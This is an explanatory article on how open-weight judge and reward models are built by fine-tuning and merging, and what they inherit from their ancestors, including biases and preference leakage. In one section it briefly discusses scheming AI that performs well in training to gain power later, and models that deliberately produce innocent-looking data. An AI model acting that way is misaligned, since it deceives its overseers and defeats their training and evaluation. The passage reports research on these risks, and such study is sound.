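# Uncertain ancestry of merged and repeatedly fine-tuned open-weight models used as judges

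## What a judge's ancestry is and why it bears on trust

A judge is a language model used to score, rank or check the outputs of other language models. It might pick the better of two answers, mark an essay out of ten, or flag a reply as unsafe before a user sees it. The term includes reward models, which give scores that another model is trained to increase, and safety classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Many judges are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, even if the maker hasn't published the training data or code.

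Judges are used to train other models as well as to evaluate them. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, graded answers to prompts whose solutions could not be checked automatically. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super was trained with a reward model built on a larger Qwen model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) pieced both facts together from public documents. The Nemotron finding required combining the Nemotron paper, the reward model's description, and the description of its preference data.

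Hardly anyone trains a judge from scratch. The maker usually modifies weights that someone else released, which may themselves have come from a third party. This chain of weights is the judge's ancestry. The judge's training history includes the starting weights and also all the data, teachers and objectives that produced the final file. People who want to rely on a judge often know something about its ancestry and much less about its history, so it matters how much they can infer about the history from the ancestry, and whether even a complete history would be a good reason to trust the judge.

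### Terms for how one model comes from another

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. A base model is a model pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus, from which people derive later models. Many base models come from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. A checkpoint's parent is the checkpoint whose weights were its direct starting point, or one of its ingredients. The parent and the base model are often different. One of the models examined in *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. Its parent is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from Qwen weights, so the NVIDIA model has a DeepSeek parent and an Alibaba base.

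Fine-tuning is further training of an existing checkpoint, and it comes in several kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes the usual recipe for a judge. The maker collects instructions, responses and evaluations of the responses (from human annotators or from OpenAI's GPT-4), writes a prompt that asks either for the better of two responses or for a grade on one, and trains the model to produce the evaluation.
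- Preference-based fine-tuning works from pairs, a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and shifts the weights to favour the better one. Olmo 3 went through a stage of this kind, and its training script lists pairs that came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Qwen3-32B did some of the scoring for Olmo 3.

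A low-rank adapter is a way to fine-tune a model with little compute. The original weights stay frozen while training adjusts a few small matrices, whose product is added to the weights. The maker can release the adapter separately or merge it into the model, which leaves a single ordinary checkpoint. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), an adapter trained on only 256 human labels raised judges' score from 0.437 to 0.881 on LLMBar, a benchmark where surface features can mislead a judge. The same training did not help on JudgeBench, where answer length doesn't indicate which answer is better. Such a short training step is easy to leave out of a model's description, even though it determines whether the judge is good enough for some uses.

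Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller but adds some rounding error to every weight. A judge with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging computes a new checkpoint from the weights of two or more others, usually as a weighted average. For example, someone might average a fine-tune that grades mathematics well with one that grades dialogue well, hoping for a judge that can do both.

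Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. An early judge, *JudgeLM* (2023), learned from a large set of GPT-4's written judgments. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights, so JudgeLM cannot contain any of them, but it did learn GPT-4's preferences about answers. Weight ancestry, meaning descent by copying and changing weights, therefore needs to be distinguished from learning through outputs. Chang and colleagues draw the line differently, following a Cisco definition under which formal distillation counts as model provenance but training on another model's synthetic data does not by itself.

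### The argument from training to trust

Someone might argue that a judge deserves trust because careful experts labelled its training data. That argument depends on two premises: that this judge went through this training, and that such training tends to produce judges with the property people want, such as verdicts that follow the quality of an answer and ignore its length or author. Uncertain ancestry undermines the first premise, and the second is in dispute even when nobody doubts the first.

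Versions of the argument appear in safety work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a very capable system is safe to deploy. Two AI systems debate a question during training and are rewarded according to a human judge's verdict. If the set-up favours honesty, the systems could learn to be honest. Anthropic has made the argument about a real system, its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rests partly on three claims about training: that the worst kinds of misbehaviour would have left visible signs in the training data, that the training tasks did not reward seeking power, and that similar training had not previously produced models with coherent bad goals. Anthropic rated the protection these claims provide together as "moderately strong".

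The mildest objection to the second premise is that objectives are approximations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they often capture only part of what developers intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) go further and describe goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that earns good results in training and bad ones in new situations, even though the designers specified the task correctly. For example, if the better answers in a judge's training data also happened to be longer, a preference for length would have fitted the labels. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the most worrying version of the objection, which is that a system that wants power later has a reason to do well in training now, so a very wide range of goals is compatible with good training performance. Carlsmith put the chance of this outcome at 25% for goal-directed systems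 sophisticated enough to scheme, if developers train them with baseline methods. That condition probably excludes most of today's small open-weight judges, but a judge could learn to prefer length without any such sophistication.

Anthropic concedes much of this. Its list of possible sources of misalignment includes some that monitoring the later training stages would miss: habits left over from pretraining, bad generalization from individually harmless examples, and a model that deliberately produces innocent-looking data.

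An argument from ancestry requires a lot of information, and in a closely related case, even a reviewer with far better access than any user of a downloaded judge relied partly on behaviour. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that a model from Anthropic's standard training is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals. But it rejects what is effectively an argument from ancestry, that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to inherit some of the confidence people had in that model. METR thought the changes in scale and training were plausibly large enough to block any strong assurance of this kind. It also wrote that it would have been less confident overall if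 the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Even a model's developer can be wrong about how it was trained. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which the company had meant to avoid, and that the error had also affected Opus 4.6. Later in the year, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. These errors occurred at a company that keeps extensive records and publishes its mistakes, and a hobbyist who averages two downloaded checkpoints probably keeps fewer records.

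A judge's history is still useful evidence about it. Most users want something more modest than proof that a model has no hidden goals, and for modest claims there is direct evidence that origins matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases, keeping the source and quantity of preference data fixed. Ancestry also matters for independence. If a judge and the model it grades share ancestry, a high grade may partly reflect their similarity. Still, Chang and colleagues are right to add that lineage only shows how a model could have inherited a trait, and that separate testing is needed to find out whether it did.

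### Five questions about origin

"Where does this judge come from?" is really several questions, and much confusion comes from answering an easy one and treating the hard ones as settled:

1. Does the judge share weight ancestry with a known model?
2. Which checkpoint is its parent, or which checkpoints are its parents?
3. What operations turned the parents into the judge, and in what order and proportions?
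4. What data did the training use, and which other models wrote, labelled or filtered it?
5. What did the training objectives reward?

Evidence that two models share ancestry does not establish which, if either, is the other's parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score, computed from two models' weights, that perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models on the paper's benchmarks. The score is symmetric, so a high value could mean that either model descends from the other or that both descend from a common base. Determining the direction of descent requires other evidence, which in the study by Chang and colleagues came from release documents.

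Someone who knows a judge's parent model may still not know how that parent was modified to make the judge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) separates the question of what a model is from the question "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" Two judges can have the same parent even if one is a 4-bit copy and the other has undergone extensive reinforcement learning. For merged models, the proportions also matter, because an average that gives one parent 90% of the weight may behave quite differently from an even split of the same two models.

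The operations don't reveal the data either. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgments, but the term "supervised fine-tuning" would also describe training a judge on the judgments of a panel of physicians. Across four well-documented model releases, Adhikesaven and colleagues verified 350 links in which an upstream model or dataset had helped to generate, filter or otherwise process training data, but only 28 in which one model's weights descended from another's. Both counts are lower bounds, because they include only what developers disclosed. Many of the data links leave little or no trace in the finished weights, so even the most careful comparison of checkpoints could miss them. Some Nemotron models started from Qwen weights and others from NVIDIA's own, but a model in the second group may still have been trained on text that a Qwen model generated.

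Finally, a model's training data do not determine its training objective. One set of answer pairs can train a chatbot to write like the preferred answers, a reward model to score them higher, or a judge to explain in prose why they are better. How much the choice of objective matters varies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports one measurement, from an AI research agent that searched for ways to make the small model Qwen3.5-2B less sycophantic (less prone to tell users what they want to hear). When limited to plain supervised fine-tuning, the agent could not match its own unrestricted results, even with complete freedom to construct the data. Most of the shortfall came from the objective. The researchers treat this result, for one failing in one model, as a case study, but it shows that a complete list of datasets can omit the part of training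 that had the most effect.

### A hypothetical judge

The following case is invented but realistic. A team downloads an 8-billion-parameter judge, J, to grade answers from a customer-service chatbot. J's model card, the description published with it, names one well-known base model, B. In fact, J is a merge of two fine-tunes of B, called P and U. P was trained on published human preference labels and has a proper card. U was trained to reproduce the verdicts of a commercial model, T. It has no card, and its author has since deleted the model. The person who made J gave P 60% of the weight and U 40%, was satisfied with the benchmark scores, and uploaded the result.

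The card is accurate but incomplete. A comparison of weights would probably confirm that J descends from B, but this would not confirm the card's whole account, because B is J's grandparent. Comparing J with P would also show a close relationship, and the team might well conclude that J is P with a little extra training. U is no longer available for comparison. T would not show up as a relative, since J contains none of its weights, but T's preferences may still influence J's verdicts. If the chatbot under test also runs on T, the team is using a grader that partly learned its standards from the model it is grading.

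The fact that J "builds on B and learned from human preferences" is not enough reason to trust it. The human labels were used to train P, whereas U's training rewarded agreement with T, including agreement with T's mistakes. J itself was produced by averaging weights, and no training objective was applied to the merged model. The team would have to check separately whether J kept whatever P gained from careful labelling.

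## How open-weight judges are assembled by fine-tuning and merging

J is hypothetical, but most real judges go through similar stages. Pretraining produces a base model, instruction tuning turns it into an assistant, and judge-specific tuning turns the assistant into a judge. Someone may then merge the judge with other models or compress it for release. Each stage produces new weights with no record of the old ones, so undocumented details are hard to recover.

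### From base model to judge

Much of a judge's training history is already missing from the base model, before any fine-tuning or merging. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, far too little to store the trillions of words and word fragments it was trained on. Unless the developer publishes the training text, users can't find out what most of it was.

Instruction tuning teaches the base model to follow requests and hold a conversation. It usually takes several rounds of training, and the developer may release only the last checkpoint, which can hide even a merge. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a team that built a corporate assistant by training one supervised checkpoint and copying it into three separate reinforcement learning runs, which rewarded following instructions, calling software functions correctly, and general quality. The team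 then merged the three results, because training on several rewards at once had made the model worse at following instructions. Anyone who fine-tuned a judge from this assistant could truthfully list the assistant as its only parent, and the three reward signals would not appear on the judge's card.

The next step is to fine-tune the model for judging. Singh, Xu and colleagues write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers now often prefer this to prompting a frontier model, because a smaller tuned judge can perform better and resist common biases. A tuned judge can also be fine-tuned again. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes one case in which Meta fine-tuned Llama-2-7B into the safety classifier Llama Guard, and another team fine-tuned Llama Guard into Aegis-Guard. Aegis-Guard has two variants, Defensive and Permissive, which share a parent and a dataset, so knowing the parent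 and dataset is not enough to identify the variant.

Developers usually do not fully disclose the data they use to train a judge. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of 13 safety classifiers. For the original Llama Guard, it lists 13,997 examples from a public dataset and "in-house data". It gives no count for versions 2 and 3, and its whole entry for Llama Guard 4 is "in-house data". Anyone who builds on these models therefore inherits labelling decisions they cannot inspect.

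Many judge makers train a low-rank adapter and then fold it into the model. If a layer's original weights are $W$ and the adapter's two small matrices are $B$ and $A$, the released layer is $W + BA$. Someone with the parent model can subtract $W$ to recover the adapter's contribution, apart from rounding, but without the parent they can't separate the original weights from the new training. Developers also call this step "merging", which makes it easy to confuse with combining several full models. The model card for MarkrAI's *K-SafeGuard*, a Korean safety classifier, uses "merge" in this sense, and the only full model involved is one from the Korean company Kakao.

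### How merging combines weights

Merges of complete checkpoints usually involve no further training. The simplest kind is the weighted average. If the ingredients have weights $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$, then

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1.$$

A model with only two weights shows how merging can dilute the changes made by fine-tuning. The base is (1.00, 1.00), fine-tune A is (1.10, 1.00), and fine-tune B is (1.00, 1.20). In a merge of 60% A and 40% B, the first weight is 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 1.06 and the second is 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 1.20 = 1.08. The merged model, (1.06, 1.08), keeps +0.06 of A's +0.10 change and +0.08 of B's +0.20 change.

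Task arithmetic works with the changes directly. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from, so A's task vector is (0.10, 0) and B's is (0, 0.20). The merge scales the task vectors and adds them to the base weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k (\theta_k - \theta_0).$$

With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, this again gives (1.06, 1.08). *ACLArena* (2026) notes that the base cancels out whenever the coefficients sum to 1, which leaves a plain average. Other coefficients give results that no average of A and B can produce. If both coefficients are 1, the merge applies both changes in full and gives (1.10, 1.20).

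The merged file contains only the final numbers. An equal average of (1.12, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.16) would also give (1.06, 1.08), and ordinary fine-tuning could end at the same values. Someone who has A and B can solve for the proportions, but without them, infinitely many combinations of parents and proportions fit the result.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between two weight vectors where averaging follows a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the vectors and $t$ is B's share, then

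$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_B, \qquad \cos\Omega = \frac{\theta_A \cdot \theta_B}{\lVert\theta_A\rVert\,\lVert\theta_B\rVert}.$$

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions shortens the result, and following the arc avoids this. In the example the angle is only about 8 degrees, and SLERP with $t = 0.4$ gives roughly (1.062, 1.083), very close to the average. Fine-tunes of the same base tend to point in nearly the same direction, so the choice between SLERP and averaging often matters little.

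TIES and DARE both edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose A raised a weight by 0.10 and B lowered it by 0.04. A plain average would raise it by 0.03, but TIES would keep A's full 0.10 and ignore B's change. DARE deletes a random fraction $p$ of the changes and divides the rest by $1-p$, so the expected total stays the same. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. DARE-Linear then averages the edited task vectors, while DARE-TIES applies the TIES direction rule before averaging.

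These methods lose more information than averaging does. A weight where TIES ignored B has no trace of B, and nobody can repeat a DARE merge exactly without the random seed. Knowing which method was used isn't enough to reproduce a merge either, because the settings also matter. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen3 models. Its TIES merges kept the largest 10% of changes and scaled the result by 0.1. Applying TIES to the same 12 models with other settings could produce a different checkpoint.

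### Why the ingredients usually share a base

Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces one that works much worse than either, even if the two have the same architecture and perform equally well. One reason is that the order of the hidden units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose network X has two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and 3. Network Y has the same units in the opposite order, with the outgoing connections swapped to match, so X and Y compute the same function. Their average has two identical units with incoming weight 2 and computes a different function. A simple network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units has $(n!)^L$ equivalent orderings (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*), so two networks that started from different random weights will almost never line up. *Model Merging* (2026) also treats this mismatch as a main obstacle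 to averaging independently trained models.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem because every fine-tune starts from the base model's ordering of units. The changes are usually small, so a given unit in A still has roughly the same function as the corresponding unit in B.

Researchers test whether two models are compatible by moving along the straight line between their weights and measuring the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The barrier is the amount by which the worst point on the line exceeds the worse of the two endpoints:

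$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - \max\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1), \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big).$$

Two models have linear mode connectivity when there is almost no barrier between them. Song and Zheng also show that the loss of an even average exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most $\frac{\beta}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models therefore cuts this bound to a quarter, and fine-tunes of one base are usually close together. Song and Zheng leave open why the low-loss region around a large language model is wide enough to contain such different fine-tunes.

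A judge being a merge is good but not conclusive evidence that its ingredients share a base, because merging sometimes works without one. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that large models from separate pretraining runs can also have linear mode connectivity, though the results differed between the Pythia and OLMo families. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports that averaging Qwen models of different sizes worked when one model contributed only a small share, but success depended on the pair, the direction of the merge and the task.

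Merging does not always help, even when the models share a base. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers averaged a reward model for images with the model it had started from, hoping to preserve visual reasoning. The unmerged reward model still predicted preferences best, and merging did not improve visual understanding.

### Compressed copies

Many people download a quantized or converted copy of a judge, often from someone other than its maker. For example, *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* is a copy of Meta's safety classifier hosted by another account. GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

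Rounding removes some of the evidence about a merge. In the two-weight example, rounding to one decimal place turns (1.06, 1.08) into (1.1, 1.1). It also turns a merge of 70% A and 30% B, (1.07, 1.06), into (1.1, 1.1), so the two merges become indistinguishable. Real formats round less coarsely and real models have billions of weights, so a general resemblance to a parent survives better than fine details of the merge recipe.

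A copy can also lose the written record. mergekit, a widely used merging tool, reads the merge recipe from a short configuration file and generates some basic text for the model card. In mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, a merge on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the configuration file is 433 bytes of a 16.1-gigabyte repository. If someone converts the weights without copying that file, the new version lacks the best description of how the model was made.

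### Prometheus 2, a documented merge

The best-known merged judge is *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), an open-weight model designed to both grade a single answer from 1 to 5 and pick the better of two. Kim, Suk and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and made a larger version from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1. Mistral AI had already instruction-tuned both base models.

The team trained the judges on two datasets. The first, the Feedback Collection, has 100,000 graded answers with written explanations, five answers for each of 20,000 instructions, which GPT-4 had generated for the first Prometheus model in 2023. For the second, the Preference Collection, the team paired the five answers to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which gave 200,000 comparisons. The existing grades determined the winner of each pair, and GPT-4-1106 wrote an explanation comparing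 the two answers. Human involvement in this second dataset was mostly a quality check, in which five annotators examined a sample of 200 items and found that 99.5% of the explanations were coherent with the verdict.

The team trained one copy of the Mistral model on the Feedback Collection and another on the Preference Collection, then merged the two. For comparison, it trained a third copy on both datasets together. The table shows each judge's average correlation with GPT-4's grades on three grading benchmarks and its average percentage agreement with human choices on three ranking benchmarks. "One format" means the judge trained only on the format being tested.

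| Training | 7B, grading | 7B, ranking | 8x7B, grading | 8x7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 0.417 | 64.06 | 0.541 | 74.56 |
| One format | 0.539 | 72.61 | 0.625 | 75.36 |
| Both formats jointly | 0.485 | 73.06 | 0.595 | 75.29 |
| Merge of two judges | 0.624 | 73.50 | 0.670 | 79.15 |

Merging clearly beat joint training at grading. For ranking, merging's advantage with the 7B model was under half a percentage point, and joint training won by more than five points on one of the three benchmarks, HHH Alignment. To check whether averaging any two judges would help, Kim and colleagues merged two that had trained on the same format with different random seeds, which slightly lowered the average scores. They concede that they cannot explain why merging works so well here.

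The grading results also need some caution, because one GPT-4 model wrote the training feedback and another supplied the reference grades. On FLASK, a benchmark that includes human grades, the 7B judge's correlation with the human grades was 0.545, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4-1106.

Prometheus 2 is one of the best-documented judges, but its recipe is still unclear. The paper's main text gives DARE-Linear as the merge method for the 7B model, while a table of settings lists plain linear averaging with equal shares. The headline scores match the DARE-Linear experiment (0.666 on Vicuna Bench, against 0.642 for linear averaging), so the settings table is probably wrong.

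Two of the paper's formulas are also doubtful. The task arithmetic formula uses coefficients that sum to 1, which should make it identical to linear averaging, but the two methods scored 0.582 and 0.652 at grading, so the experiment must have differed from the formula. The SLERP formula scales each model's weights to length 1 and takes a weighted average, which would shrink the two-weight example to about (0.70, 0.71). The team ran its merges with mergekit, so the SLERP mistake is probably only in the write-up. Even so, someone reproducing the released weights from the paper might have to try several recipes.

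The model card for prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0* has less detail. It names Mistral-Instruct without a version number, gives the sizes of the two datasets and mentions "weight merging", but omits the merge method, the proportions and the identities of the two judges that were merged. It also notes that OpenAI's terms of use apply to the generated data, which is a clue about the teacher.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

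Recent judges often start from a model that another company has already tuned. Skywork, a Chinese developer, lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base of the 8-billion-parameter reward model in its Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper on the series, reports that the reward models were trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has the same Meta parent, and the company's overview describes adapter training on "approved datasets". *TRACE* names a dataset of 514,617 examples for what appears to be the same classifier, but its table shortens the parent's name to "Llama-3.1", so a reader relying on the table alone would miss Meta's instruction tuning.

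A model's card often names its parent, but not always in a form that software can use. OpenRubrics, a research project, released two judges that it had fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The machine-readable part of the card for *RubricRM-8B-Judge* is empty or missing, and the text gives the parent as "Qwen3/Qwen3-8B", although Alibaba's account is called "Qwen". The card for the later judge, *RubricARROW 8B Judge*, gives the right name. A Hugging Face employee, nielsr, proposed its machine-readable entry in *Add metadata and link to paper*, and the project accepted it. The entry's label, "base_model", could also mislead readers, since Qwen3-8B is already instruction-tuned.

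Other cards list the parent but give little detail about the judge's own training. *Model Card for Qwen3-4B-maxcov-fa*, an automatically generated card for a reward model published by selink, lists the parent and the exact versions of five software libraries, but its training section has only one sentence about the method and lists no dataset. VisionXLab's *FIRM Gen 8B* lists a dataset, "gen_reward_sft", but three sections still contain the placeholder "More information needed".

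Developers also use merging when designing judges. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) presents a safety classifier for many policies, which its developers improved by merging it with classifiers for single policies. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model first trained with several parallel subnetworks, called experts. Its developers then merged the experts by averaging them into one ordinary layer, so the finished model has a standard layout with no separate experts. They fixed one expert's share in advance and learned the others' shares from preference data. This is unusual because a training objective helped choose the proportions.

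A Korean safety classifier shows how much a card can leave out even when every entry on it is correct. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, worked at the telecommunications company KT and wanted a classifier for Korean text. They took the difference between Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Llama 3.1 model it came from, and added it to a Korean-language Llama model from another company, NCSoft:

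$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{NCSoft}} + (\theta_{\text{Llama Guard 3}} - \theta_{\text{Llama 3.1}}).$$

They applied no scaling and took the word embeddings, output layer and normalization weights from NCSoft's model unchanged. Before the team did any training, the summed model scored 91.62 on KT's own Korean test set, compared with 82.05 for Llama Guard 3. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed harms and false alarms. The team then fine-tuned the model on partial answers so that it could stop a harmful reply midway, and its score rose to 98.38.

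On the card for the released model, K-intelligence's *Content Binary Guard* (2025), KT lists Llama-3.1-8B as the only base model. NCSoft's model does not appear there. Llama Guard 3 appears only as a competitor in the results table, so a reader would have to open the linked paper to learn that it was also used to build the model.

*NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges*, by the Hugging Face user anjohn0077, later combined KT's classifier with four other Llama models, including one called a "truth-judge" and others for medicine and law. Its model card is better than most, since it names all five models, gives them equal weight and explains the merging method, a version of SLERP for more than two models. The card also states that the five models share a base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but KT's card lists the classifier's base as Llama-3.1-8B, the version without instruction tuning. The new card doesn't mention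 Llama Guard 3 or NCSoft's model, so a reader would have to go to KT's card and then to KT's paper to find them.

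## What a judge inherits from its ancestors

An unlisted ancestor, like Llama Guard 3 in KT's classifier, matters to users only if it affects the judge's verdicts. Experiments show that ancestry can lead a judge to keep its base model's biases, favour answers from related models, approve mistakes it would make itself, and retain bad behaviour that later training seemed to remove. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, and much of it concerns models that share a developer or a teacher but no weights.

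### Values and biases from the base model

The clearest evidence of inheritance through weights is the difference in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* measured this difference by having the models score every entry in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma group did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already assigned probabilities to these words that differed in the same way, so the difference predates the reward training.

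Fine-tuning reduces this difference but doesn't always remove it. When the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In their experiments, offsetting it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000. A preference for "love" over "freedom" probably has little effect on a judge's algebra grades, but it could affect its grades for advice or essays.

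Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how the base model and the fine-tuning data influence a model's biases. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a clustering score where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the base leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. None of these models was a judge, but a judge with an anchoring bias might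 well give a higher grade if its prompt mentioned an earlier high grade.

### Favouring relatives

Showing that a judge favours its relatives is difficult, because the relatives may simply give better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from the same four families, with no judge assessing its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest. This accounted for most of the contrast between the two families on the obvious measure of bias, which is how much more often a judge supports its own family's answers than other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased.

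Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers. Gemma's answers received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three, an advantage of 8.4 points. The advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. The advantage did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons, but this control is noisy because the two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they labelled.

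Familiarity may partly explain the same-family effect. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token (a word or word fragment) to text from their own family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, but this correlation doesn't prove that predictable text causes higher scores.

Models in the same family also don't necessarily share weights. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, for example, are not fine-tunes of each other. So the study doesn't show how much a judge would favour a model fine-tuned from the judge's own parent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias for medical questions, where judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so self-preference could explain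 some or all of the effect.

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They compared the trained models in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama as the judges.

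Their preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate of the student trained on model $i$'s answers when model $j$ is the judge. Then

$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i)-AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j)-AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right),$$

$$AVG(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i)+WR(i,j)}{2}.$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is the judge. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that. The same is true of Gemini's student with the judges swapped, so the score is 20%. A score of zero means that, on average, changing the judge makes no difference.

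Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. They used Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
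| A model from the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Li and colleagues describe the second and third rows as "inheritance", but no weights passed from the judge to the student. They trained one Mistral model on the judge's answers, had it write new answers, and trained a second Mistral model on those. The second model benefited almost as much as a student trained directly on the judge's answers. In the "same series" test, GPT-4 Turbo judged a student of GPT-4o, and in the "different series" test the judge was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A shared brand name is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a direct teaching relationship.

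The effect also varied with the models compared. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Two judges with the same bias would also produce a score near zero, so these scores don't show that either judge was impartial.

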